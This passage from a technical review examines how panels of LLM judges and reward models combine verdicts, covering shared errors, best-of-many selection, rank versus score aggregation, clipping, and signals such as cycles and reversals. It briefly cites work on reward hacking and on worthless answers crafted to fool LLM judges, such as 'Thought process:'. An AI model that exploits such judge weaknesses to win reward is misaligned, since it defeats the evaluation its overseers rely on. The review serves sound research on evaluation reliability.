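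A second model of this type, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result (87 percent against 48). A panel's median verdict never did reliably better than its most accurate judge.

Some of these shared errors may not be misjudgments of quality. In Jev's sample, human raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, clearer instructions might correct a mistake that no aggregation rule could. The same caution applies to Kohli's study, because Kohli defines the most common human answer as correct. Any reading that the models share and most people reject therefore counts as a shared error.

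### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab, makes the argument precise for numerical scores. Suppose every judge has been calibrated to the scale of quality, so that judge j gives response i the score q_i + e_ij, where q_i is the response's quality and e_ij is the judge's error. That error is the sum of the panel's average error on the response, ē_i, and the judge's departure from that average, e_ij − ē_i. The average error shifts the panel's mean score. The departures add up to zero across the panel, so they don't affect the mean, but they account for all the disagreement among the judges.

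Suppose the three judges' errors on P are +1, +1 and +1. The judges agree, but their mean is one point too high. If the errors are instead +2, −1 and −1, the judges disagree widely, yet their mean is correct. Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging removes.

In the simplest model, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part with variance V_c and an independent part with variance V_u. The variance of the mean error across k judges is then V_c + V_u/k. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the effective number of votes has a ceiling.

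One might hope to estimate the shared part from the scores and subtract it. A short proof rules this out:

1. Choose any set of numbers h_i, one for each response, that average zero.
2. Suppose the true qualities were q_i + h_i instead of q_i, and every judge's error were e_ij − h_i instead of e_ij.
3. The scores would be (q_i + h_i) + (e_ij − h_i) = q_i + e_ij, exactly as before.
4. The disagreement would also be the same, but the panel's average error on each response would now be ē_i − h_i.

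Both accounts fit the scores perfectly, and more scores from the same judges would not show which is correct. In the example, the mean z-scores were 0.67 for P, 0.31 for Q, −0.22 for R and −0.75 for S. If the judges' errors average to zero for each of the four, those are the true qualities and P is best. But if the panel overrates P by 0.9 and underrates each of the others by 0.3, the true qualities are −0.23 for P, 0.61 for Q, 0.08 for R and −0.45 for S, so Q is best and P is third.

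The proof also covers ranks, since the same scores always produce the same ranks. It covers Dawid–Skene, AGORA and every other method that uses only the panel's evaluations. These methods can succeed only by adding an assumption that excludes one of the two accounts.

CARE, for example, normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on answers known to be worthless and designed to fool LLM judges. A majority vote accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67 percent of the time, while CARE's version for discrete verdicts never did. With the word "Solution", however, CARE reduced the rate only from 56 to 37 percent. A structural assumption can remove much shared error, but one cannot tell from the scores alone when it has failed.

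### Choosing the best of many responses

Shared error does more damage when someone uses the panel to select a response. A response can win because it is good or because the panel overrates it, and a larger candidate set is more likely to include one that the panel overrates badly.

Let v be the variance of the panel's mean error among the responses to a prompt. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chance that a given response has a mean error above t is at most exp(−t²/2v). With K responses, the chance that any of them does is at most K times as large. This limit falls below 1 only when t exceeds

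√(2v · log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of the chosen response is no greater than this, apart from any constant error that affects every response equally. With v equal to 1, the bound is 1.67 for 4 responses, 2.63 for 32 and 3.72 for 1,024. The bound therefore grows slowly, but it never levels off.

The expected loss of quality, compared with the best response in the set, is at most twice the bound. The chosen response scores at least as high as the best one, so its quality cannot fall short by more than the difference between the errors in their scores.

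Adding judges lowers v, but not below the part that comes from their shared errors. If their scores had the same error correlation as Kohli's verdicts on MNLI, nine judges would reduce the bound by about 32 percent compared with one judge, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 37 percent. Both figures apply to an upper limit on losses, and actual losses may be much smaller. The result also depends on the assumption about extreme errors, which can fail even when the variance is known.

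The paper compares six rules on real responses. Five reward models from three families scored 32 answers to each of several grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and an answer key showed which answers were correct. On the 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave 12 correct answers. Using each answer's lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting models by how their errors vary together each gave 13. CARE gave 11, and relying on the model that had done best on other problems gave 9. None of the five alternatives differed reliably from the mean.

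The number of judges had a clearer effect. The mean score of all five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge did (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated the selected answers less.

This is weak evidence that the rule does not matter. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3 percent of the time, and even a perfect rule would have found a correct answer on just 44 of the test problems. The mean differs from four of the other five rules by one problem. All six rules work on scores, so the experiment does not compare rank-based with score-based aggregation.

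### The best judge and the average judge

Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a hard test, because nobody can identify that judge without labels. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues' influential 2024 study in favour of LLM panels compared them with the average judge. By that standard, Kohli's panel also did well on MNLI, where its majority vote beat its nine members' average of 67.5 percent by 4.5 points.

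The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate on SNLI. Choosing Claude for its SNLI result would have given 68.3 percent accuracy on MNLI, compared with the panel's 72.0 percent. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing the wrong judge, even when it is no more accurate than the best one. If labels are available to identify the best judge, using it alone may be more accurate and cheaper than using a panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels of small language models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

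A panel sometimes beats its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different prompts, on whether the text of a product listing supported a stated attribute such as colour. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, much like Kohli's panel. Yet its majority vote was right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for the best judge and 88.0 percent for the average one.

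That advantage is probably too large. For 89 percent of the 12,726 products, the reference label was counted as correct only because the panel agreed with the label the data generator had intended. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93 percent and could raise or lower the best judge's. None of the 12 was among the sample's 100 unanimous verdicts, which suggests that unanimity was more trustworthy here than on MNLI, although soаsmall a sample cannot rule out an error rate of around 3 percent.

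The experiment also somewhat supports mixing models. Three judges from different families, using the same prompt, were right 91.8 percent of the time on average. Three prompts given to one model reached 89.9 percent.

### What the average correlation leaves out

Two panels with the same number of effective votes can differ greatly in accuracy. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. That rate matters because a rule that selects one of the models' answers fails whenever every answer is wrong.

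Two panels of judges can have the same pairwise correlations but very different accuracy under majority vote. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right half the time. On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on each remaining quarter a different judge is the only one wrong. Every pair of judges has a correlation of zero, and the majority is right 75 percent of the time. If instead all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and a different judge is the only one right on each remaining quarter, the correlations are still zero, but the majority is right only 25 percent of the time.

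Real panels are less contrived, and their average correlation can be a good guide to how accurate a majority vote will be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a statistical model that allowed for this correlation predicted the accuracy of majority votes to within two percentage points. The average correlation is less reliable for predicting the rare cases in which a whole group fails. When Chen gave 67 AI models 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 2.1 percent. The AI models were solving problems, not judging, and the 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems.

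The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning, but it cannot show that better aggregation is impossible. Kohli's limit of 11 percent describes two methods on four datasets. AGORA's gains over the mean were also small. But Balasubramanian and colleagues achieved much larger gains over a majority vote by letting the dependence between judges vary with the true answer, which Kohli did not try.

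*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the correlations between models' answers to estimate each model's accuracy without labels, then weights the models' votes accordingly. The method beat majority voting on the paper's benchmarks. But the main proofs assume that errors are independent once the correct answer is known, so they do not explain why the method should work when errors are shared.

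Ai and colleagues also examine the "surprisingly popular" rule, which is designed for crowds whose majority is wrong and chooses the answer that receives more votes than expected. In a human crowd, people who know an unfamiliar fact often expect to be outvoted, so the correct answer can receive more votes than people predict. Ai and colleagues estimate the expected votes from how the models' answers usually correlate, and prove that the rule then has no advantage over a majority vote. But they assume independence, so there is no shared mistake for the rule to correct. Asking each judge to predict the others' verdicts would add information beyond the votes, but it would help only if some judges knew that the rest were likely to be wrong.

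### Checks from outside the panel

The proof that scores cannot reveal a shared error does not apply when there is an external anchor, a measure of quality that does not come from the panel. The clearest cases are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of tests for a computer program. If the prompt in the example has a checkable answer and P gets it wrong, then A and B have made the same mistake, and we can discover this without assuming anything about their reliability.

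Human checks can serve the same purpose if they include items on which the judges agree. Scarinci and colleagues sent experts every product on which the panel contradicted the intended label, along with a random sample of 400 cases in which the panel agreed with it. They used the random sample to estimate how often the panel and the data generator were wrong together, which the contested cases could not have shown.

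For open-ended writing, researchers often use a stronger judge as the anchor. If the anchor overrates a response by one point, every judge on the panel appears to underrate it by one point, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but measuring it against one noisy anchor gave 1.626.

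Their remedy is to measure the panel's errors against two anchors and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Noise that affects only one anchor cancels out, and in the simulation the estimate fell to 0.623. This works only if the anchors' own errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's errors. If the anchors are two language models trained on similar data, their errors may be related for the same reasons the judges' errors are.

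Real anchors can also contradict each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither on the panel. The models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there was no answer key to show which model was closer to the truth. Even with an answer key for the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were too few to guarantee a useful limit on the panel's error, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

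## What is lost when score gaps are discarded

No rule can remove an error that every judge shares, but some rules use more of the judges' information than others. Most comparisons of rank-based and score-based methods show little about the value of score gaps, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as how they weight the judges. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the judges fixed and change only the form of their verdicts.

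### Turning ratings into wins

Ahn ran such an experiment on the panels used to test AGORA, the method that weights judges by their estimated reliability. Ahn converted each judge's ratings into pairwise verdicts, in which the higher-rated item won and equal ratings tied. The table shows average Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The last row gives the average number of other items each judge compared with a given item, calculated from Ahn's sampling rule.

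| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratings | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Bradley–Terry on the wins | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.708 | 0.685 | 0.444 | 0.359 |
| AGORA, one dimension at a time | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Pairwise AGORA | 0.538 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.363 |
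| Comparisons per item | 49 | 31 | 49 | 139 | 49 | 2.5 |

On all of WMT22, the correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.359, but this drop may partly reflect sparse sampling rather than the loss of the gaps. The 19,725 translations form about 195 million pairs, of which Ahn sampled 25,000. At that rate, about 8 percent of the translations would appear in no pair. The basic Bradley–Terry model also drops ties, which reduces its data further. The mean, by contrast, had five ratings for every translation.

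When each judge compared every pair of 50 translations, Bradley–Terry did slightly better than the mean. The two versions of AGORA, which both estimate reliability, differed by at most 0.002 on the 50-item samples. The drop on the full dataset therefore comes mostly from comparing too few pairs.

Topical-Chat is harder to explain this way, because Bradley–Terry lost 0.018 there even with 139 comparisons per response. Discarded score gaps are unlikely to be the whole reason, since judges scored two of the six dimensions only 0 or 1, where every nonzero gap is the same size. Dropped ties may account for some of the loss.

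Another of Ahn's tests supports the same conclusion. One version of AGORA learned how each judge used the rating levels but gave all judges equal reliability. It did not use the numerical distance between adjacent levels, yet it matched or beat the mean in five of the six columns.

These results apply to whole-number ratings on scales of at most five points, so ranking discards at most four gaps per judge. They are weaker evidence about reward models, whose scores are unbounded, or about judges who use a 100-point scale.

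### Unequal gains

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that can be much further apart. The judge is a language model that checks a response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "cites a source". The score for each criterion is the model's log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no", and the reward is the average of these scores. Although a single model does all the scoring, the criteria raise the same problem as a panel of judges, because a point on one criterion may not mean the same as a point on another.

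The gain of criterion k, written Δ_k, is the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. If Y_ik is 1 when response i satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise, the score is

D_ik = a_k + Δ_k·Y_ik + ε_ik,

where a_k is the average score of responses that fail the criterion and ε_ik is the residual, the part of the score that the other terms leave unexplained. Let S_i be the number of criteria that response i satisfies, K the number of criteria and Δ̄ the average gain. The difference between the rewards of two responses is then exactly

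R_i − R_j = Δ̄(S_i − S_j)/K + Σ_k (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk)/K + Σ_k (ε_ik − ε_jk)/K.

The first term is the base signal, which favours the response that satisfies more criteria if the average gain is positive. The second term comes from the unequal gains, and the third from the residuals.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5. Response i satisfies the second and third, and response j satisfies only the first. The base signal favours i by 3.3 points, but the unequal gains favour j by 6.7, so j wins even with no residuals. If i had satisfied the first two criteria and j only the third, the unequal gains would have increased i's lead.

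Fan and colleagues found this pattern in PointRubric, a dataset that labels whether each response satisfies each criterion. The raw scores from a small judge model, Mistral-7B, ordered 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4 percent when they favoured the worse one.

### Why equalising the gains made rankings worse

One possible remedy is to subtract a_k from each score and divide by Δ_k, so that every criterion has a gain of 1. When Fan and colleagues did this, the share of candidate sets that Mistral ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, even though they used the true labels, which a real panel would not have.

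Their explanation is that dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and a residual standard deviation of 4, and another has a gain of 2 and a residual standard deviation of 2. Before the division, the second criterion adds half as much noise as the first. Afterwards the standard deviations are 0.2 and 1, so the second adds five times as much as the first. The unequal gains had acted as rough reliability weights, because a judge who can barely tell whether a response meets a criterion tends to have a small gain on it.

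Part of the fall may come from how the correction was applied. If all the responses in a set satisfied a criterion, or none did, it had no gain to divide by, so its scores stayed on their original scale. Mistral's average gain on that scale was about 22, compared with 1 for the corrected criteria. A criterion that every response satisfies cannot help to separate them, so its scores add only residuals, which could now outweigh the corrected scores. At least one such criterion appeared in 27 percent of the PointRubric sets and in 79 percent of the sets in a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

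When Fan and colleagues started from probabilities between 0 and 1, where corrected and uncorrected criteria have similar ranges, the fall on PointRubric was smaller, from 74.6 to 71.7 percent. This suggests the residuals do hurt performance, but less than the headline figure implies.

The experiment is also weak evidence against calibration in general, because it estimated each gain from the few responses in one candidate set, where a gain can be tiny by chance. A large fixed pool would give steadier estimates. Z-scoring is less vulnerable because large residuals also increase the standard deviation it divides by.

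### Raw, binary, ordinal and clipped scores

Fan and colleagues then compared five ways of using the same scores. The binary version counts "yes" verdicts, and the probability version averages the judge's probabilities of "yes". The ordinal version converts the scores on each criterion into wins, ties and losses, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each criterion and averages the results.

The clipped version, their own method, needs no labels. It pools all the scores in a candidate set and splits them into a low and a high group, choosing the split that leaves the scores closest to their group's median. The two medians become the limits. The method moves any score outside these limits to the nearer one and leaves the rest unchanged.

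The table gives the percentage of candidate sets ranked entirely correctly, for Mistral and for a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Form of the scores | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Binary | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 |
| Ordinal | 66.0 | 13.8 | 84.7 | 38.8 |
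| Clipped | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Binary verdicts did worst by far, partly because this measure counts a tie as a failure whenever one response is better than the other. Choosing the best response is a fairer test, since a tie for first place earns partial credit. On that test, binary verdicts were 18 to 19 percentage points behind raw scores with Mistral, but only 1 to 4 points behind with Qwen. A weak judge makes more wrong yes-or-no decisions, so raw scores help more by showing which of them were close.

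Discarding only the gaps hurt performance much less than reducing every score to yes or no. On PointRubric, the ordinal version trailed raw scores by 9.4 points with Mistral but nearly matched them with Qwen. On RubricHub-6, it did slightly better than raw scores with Qwen. Its weakness is that it counts trivial differences. If two responses both clearly satisfy a criterion, the order of their scores is mostly noise, but the ordinal version still records a win for one of them.

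Clipping beat raw scores in all four columns, though the gains were often small. On a separate PointRubric test set, it was 4.4 points ahead with Mistral and 0.6 points behind with Qwen. Most of the benefit came from limiting very high scores. Across the four columns, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 candidate sets correctly, compared with 1,004 for clipping only at the top. The harm from score gaps therefore seems to come mainly from a few extreme scores.

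In all these tests, the better response is the one that satisfies more criteria, so a response gets no credit for satisfying a criterion especially well. The tests may therefore understate how useful large score gaps are when quality varies by degree.

The form of the scores mattered more when Fan and colleagues used them to train Mistral, with Qwen as the judge. On WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Averaged over three training runs each, training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5, and on clipped scores to 52.2. They did not train on the ordinal version, so the experiment supports limiting score gaps but cannot show whether keeping them is better than using ranks.

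### Hard verdicts and soft probabilities

A hard verdict is a judge's most probable answer, and a soft verdict keeps the probability of each answer. Soft verdicts usually give better results. *JudgeMoE* trains a small network on human ratings to set the weight of each of six LLM judges for each item. When the network received only the judges' most likely scores, its combined scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.310 when it received their probability-weighted mean scores instead, and 0.367 when it received both.

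Much of the value of soft verdicts comes from breaking ties, as Wang, Zhang and Choi also found. In Fan and colleagues' data, 94 percent of Mistral's probabilities on PointRubric were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so they were almost binary. Averaging them still ranked more than twice as many candidate sets correctly as counting "yes" verdicts did, because tiny differences separated responses with equal counts. But when the better response had received fewer "yes" verdicts, the probabilities never ranked the pair correctly, while clipped scores did so 19 percent of the time.

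Hard verdicts can be better than scores when a judge's confidence varies for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Suppose judges A and B each give an 80 percent probability that P is better than Q, and C gives 0.1 percent. A majority vote chooses P. Averaging the log-odds gives P only a 20 percent chance, so Q wins. If C had given 10 percent, the average would have given P a 55 percent chance, and P would have won. C prefers Q in both cases, so the average changes the winner only because C's confidence changed. If that confidence depends on the wording of the prompt, the vote is more trustworthy than the average. Temperature scaling can correct a judge who is always overconfident by the same factor, but not one whose overconfidence varies from item to item.

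Averaging the plain probabilities limits this problem, because C can lower P's average by no more than a third. With C at 0.1 percent, P's average is still 53 percent.

*JudgeMoE* combines log-probabilities, so one judge can veto a score by giving it almost no probability. Among methods with learned weights, this did better on average than combining plain probabilities (0.407 against 0.383). But on one set of translations scored from 1 to 5, weighting all six judges equally gave a correlation of 0.002, while the best single judge reached 0.141. Removing one weak judge raised the correlation only to 0.039, so one judge's vetoes did not fully explain the low result. Retraining with the two judges that had done best on separate validation data raised the correlation to 0.165.

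*JudgeMoE* compared three aggregation rules on eight combinations of dataset and scale. Fixed weights were best on four, a smaller panel on three, and the full panel with learned weights on one. Choosing among these rules and the best single judge by their results on labelled validation data gave an average correlation of 0.373, compared with 0.337 for always using fixed weights. When labels are available, testing several rules on the task seems better than relying on a general preference for ranks or scores.

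### Averaging scores in training

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) report a poor result for averaging scores. They train a language model to write a rubric for each question, which a small judge uses to score answers. A rubric earns a high reward if it helps the judge separate a better answer from a worse one. They also train the model to answer questions, using scores based on its own rubrics.

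In one experiment, a panel of five small models replaced the single judge, and five ways of combining their evaluations into the rubric's reward were tested. The table shows how often the resulting rubrics identified the preferred answer on RewardBench 2, and the trained model's average result on twelve other benchmarks.

| Reward for the rubric | Rubric accuracy (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
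| Single judge | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Average score | 37.9 | 67.3 |
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 66.2 |
| Votes and agreement | 45.7 | 67.7 |
| Average margin and format | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| Average margin, agreement and format | 45.1 | 66.2 |

Averaging scores produced the least accurate rubrics, while the average margin, which is the mean of each judge's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one, produced the most accurate. Li and colleagues blame the poor result on differences in calibration, which they think destroyed the order of the answers. But the average margin equals the difference between the two answers' average scores, so it is just as affected by differences in the judges' scales.

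The rules using average margins also rewarded rubrics for having the correct format. In the single-judge version, adding that reward had raised accuracy from 37.2 to 46.0 percent, so the results of those rules cannot be attributed to the margins alone. The methods also rank differently when they are compared by the trained models instead of the rubrics. Averaging scores was then the second-best way of using the panel, and a single judge beat all five. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that score gaps are harmful.

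### Ranking whole systems

Many users of LLM judges want to rank systems, not individual responses. *JuStRank* (Gera et al., 2024) was an early large study of judges used this way. It combined each judge's scores over many responses from each system and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human preferences. It also examined whether judges favoured particular systems and how much they exaggerated the differences between good and bad systems.

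Discarding score gaps matters less when there are many prompts, because the share of prompts a system wins also indicates how much better it is. Suppose the difference between two systems' scores varies from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation s. The better system then wins on a share Φ(δ/s) of the prompts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share rises with δ, so wins and average scores give the same order if there are enough prompts. For closely matched systems, counting wins requires about 1.57 times as many prompts as averaging scores to reach the same precision.

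That advantage for scores depends on score differences being normally distributed. Under a double exponential distribution, where extreme differences are more common, counting wins needs only half as many prompts as averaging scores, because one very high score can shift an average a lot but counts as only one win.

Later work suggests that verdicts alone can be enough at this scale. Xu, Tan and colleagues used them to rank 20 chatbots, and the result almost matched the human-based ranking.

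Win rates and average scores can still disagree no matter how much data is collected. If system X beats system Y by one point on 60 percent of prompts and loses by four points on the rest, X has the higher win rate, but Y's average score is one point higher. The average is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid occasional large losses, provided that a four-point loss is four times as bad as a one-point loss.

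### When gaps help and when they hurt

Discarding score gaps loses much less information when the candidate set is large. Among hundreds of summaries, two that differ greatly in quality usually have many others between them, so their win rates reflect the size of the difference. This helps explain why Ahn lost almost nothing by turning ratings into wins on SummEval. With only P, Q, R and S, the order cannot show that judge A considers P far better than Q. Comparing all four with a large fixed pool of responses would recover some of that information without relying on A's scores.

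Score gaps are most useful when there are few items, when the judge is too weak to give reliable yes-or-no verdicts, or when such verdicts would produce many ties. Using them does the most harm when one extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones. Wang and Shah's theorem does not rule out this harm, because it assumes that the judges agree on the order.

Clipping is a reasonable compromise, but it also reduces the influence of a judge who has good reason to give an extreme score. Fan and colleagues' method limits the z-scores of A, B and C to between −0.56 and 1.67. This raises C's score for P from −1.34 to −0.56 and widens P's lead over Q from 0.37 to 0.62.

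## Which signals reveal an unreliable judgment

Clipping weakens C's objection to P whether or not C is right. A more selective approach looks for signs that a judge or a single verdict is unreliable. A judge who makes errors on many items should get less weight on all of them. When only one verdict is in doubt, good judges may have found the item difficult, and the best response is to have someone check it.

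The table lists the main signals. Signals that describe a judge require evaluations of many items, while the spread of scores and vote entropy can be calculated for one item or pair. No signal in the table can reveal an error that every judge makes consistently.

| Signal | Calculation | Suited to finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of calibrated scores | Standard deviation of the judges' z-scores for an item | Items on which judges disagree strongly | Disagreement that the calibration removes |
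| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of a judge's ranking with the other judges' rankings | Judges who often order items differently | Severity, and extreme scores that leave the order unchanged |
| Vote entropy | −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of judges who prefer one item of a pair | Close votes | How sure each judge was |
| Cycle rate | Share of triples in which a judge prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P | Judges whose comparisons are close to random | A consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer |
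| Reversal rate | Share of verdicts that change when the items swap places or the question is repeated | Position bias and random error | Mistakes that the judge repeats every time |
| Fitted reliability | The discrimination α_j in AGORA or 1/σ_j in BT-σ | Judges who depart from the panel's common ranking on many items | A good judge's error on one item |

### Diagnosing the example

For P, Q, R and S, the spread across the three judges depends on the form of the evaluations.

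| Response | Ranks (A, B, C) | Spread of ranks | Spread of z-scores | Spread of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 4 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 20.9 |
| Q | 2, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 43.9 |
| R | 3, 3, 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 37.2 |
| S | 4, 4, 3 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 30.4 |

P is clearly the contested response by ranks and by z-scores (1.67, 1.69 and −1.34). Vote entropy shows the same pattern: it is 0.92 for each of the three pairs that include P and zero for the other three. P looks least contested by raw scores because their spread mostly reflects how high C's scores are on its 0–100 scale.

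C disagrees with A and B only about where P ranks, though its rank correlation of −0.2 with each of them makes it look unreliable. All three put Q, R and S in the same order, so without P all the correlations would be 1. Four items are also too few to assess a judge, since a random order has a 54 percent chance of a higher correlation with A's order than C's has.

The other signals need more data. A judge who gives every item a number can't produce a cycle, and reversal rates require repeated judging. Fitted reliabilities depend on the judges' other scores, which could make C either the least or most reliable of the three.

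The table doesn't show whether C is wrong or has noticed a flaw in P that A and B missed. But the signals do show that P is the response to check if there is time for only one.

### Hidden alarms and false alarms

Ranks can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose three judges score P, Q, R and S from 1 to 10. Two give 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the third gives 9, 8, 7 and 1 because S contains dangerous advice. All three rank the four in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1 and every vote is unanimous. The scores of 6, 6 and 1 for S make the disagreement obvious.

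Z-scores calculated from these four responses hide it too. The third judge's low score increases that judge's own standard deviation, so its z-score for S is −1.69, close to the others' −1.34. The z-scores then differ most on R, which the judges scored identically. Calculating each judge's mean and standard deviation from a fixed pool of items avoids this. If each judge averaged 7 on the pool with a standard deviation of 1.5, the z-scores for S would be −0.67, −0.67 and −4.

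Raw scores can raise a false alarm when judges differ only in leniency. Suppose the three judges score four responses 9, 8, 7, 6; 7, 6, 5, 4; and 5, 4, 3, 2. The raw scores for each response have a standard deviation of 1.6. Someone who sent responses with widely spread scores to a human expert would send all four, even though the judges agree on the order and on the size of every gap. Subtracting each judge's mean reduces the spread to zero. Sunkavalli's essay judges differed widely in severity, so they would probably set off this kind of alarm on most essays.

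### Cycles

Comparing three items in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. A judge who decides each comparison by coin toss therefore produces cycles in 25 percent of triples, which is a baseline for assessing the cycle rates of real judges.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the judges assessed coherence, an average of only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples were cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each judge produced at least one cycle on a third to a half of the articles, but an article counts even if only one of its 56 triples is a cycle. Unusually high cycle rates on individual articles are a more useful signal. On one article, 30 percent of Mistral Small's triples were cycles, slightly more than the 25 percent expected from random choices.

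Cycle rates identified the worst judge but did not correctly rank the others. Mistral Small had the most cycles, and its ranking of the eight summarisation systems had almost no correlation with the human one (Kendall's τ of 0.07). Llama had the fewest cycles, yet its ranking correlated less with the human one (0.57) than Qwen's (0.64) or GPT-4o mini's (0.71). With eight systems, each step between those last three values amounts to one pair ranked differently, so the comparison is rough.

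Removing the cycles did not consistently improve agreement with the human ranking either. When Gupta and Kumar replaced each judge's win rates with the ranking that contradicted the fewest of its verdicts, agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. They suggest using cycles to find articles that people should check.

Cycles are also closely linked to fitted reliability. *Who can we trust?* compared BT-σ's reliability estimates for its eight judges with each judge's share of triples without cycles and agreement with human ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

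| Correlation of fitted reliability with | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of cycles | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with human ratings | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Fitted reliability therefore tracks consistency more closely than accuracy. The link with consistency is partly built into the model, because no set of qualities can explain a cycle, so a judge with many cycles tends to get a large σ. The link with human ratings is less certain, since the Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat was only 0.60, and with eight judges it must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

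The cycle rates probably include position bias. They averaged 0.44 for the engagingness of dialogue responses, but if every pair had one winner, six responses could form at most 8 cycles in 20 triples, a rate of 0.40. The formula in *Who can we trust?* allows higher rates because it treats the two orders of presentation as separate comparisons, so a judge can prefer a different response in each order. Some of the correlation with σ may therefore come from judges who favour the response in a particular position.

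High cycle rates may still help in choosing between hard verdicts, which give only the direction of each preference, and soft verdicts, which give probabilities. On engagingness, BT-σ's correlation with human ratings was 0.674 with hard verdicts and 0.635 with soft ones. Soft verdicts worked better on SummEval, where the preferences were generally more consistent.

### Reversals

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures contradictions within a pair by the average disagreement between a judge's verdicts when the two answers swap places. It measures contradictions across pairs by the smallest number of preferences that would have to change for all of the judge's verdicts to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that often reverses itself may be influenced by how the answers are presented or by randomness, while a judge whose verdicts are stable but don't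 fit any ranking may be applying different standards to different pairs.

A judge can also reverse its verdict when asked the same question again if the two answers are very close. The two GPT models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for each judge the figure exceeded 20 percent on eight questions. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale.

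The study treats this as evidence that forced choices exaggerate differences that the scores barely support. Its significance test found no overall difference, but that test checked for a consistent advantage across all the questions, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. A single score varied by about 0.6 points between repeats, so with 50 scores averaged, noise alone would produce a gap of only about 0.1. Some of the small gaps were therefore probably real.

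The forced choices may have been steadier than the scores. With a true gap of 0.36 points and that much noise, a judge comparing two fresh scores would favour the lower-quality answer about a third of the time. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, so there was little room for their scores to differ.

Because the order of the answers varied at random between trials, these reversals mix position bias with chance. Repeating the question several times in each order can separate the two. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero lowered the reversal rates to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. At the default temperature, the majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time, but on the least stable questions even 50 verdicts were not enough to be that reliable.

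### Which reversals matter

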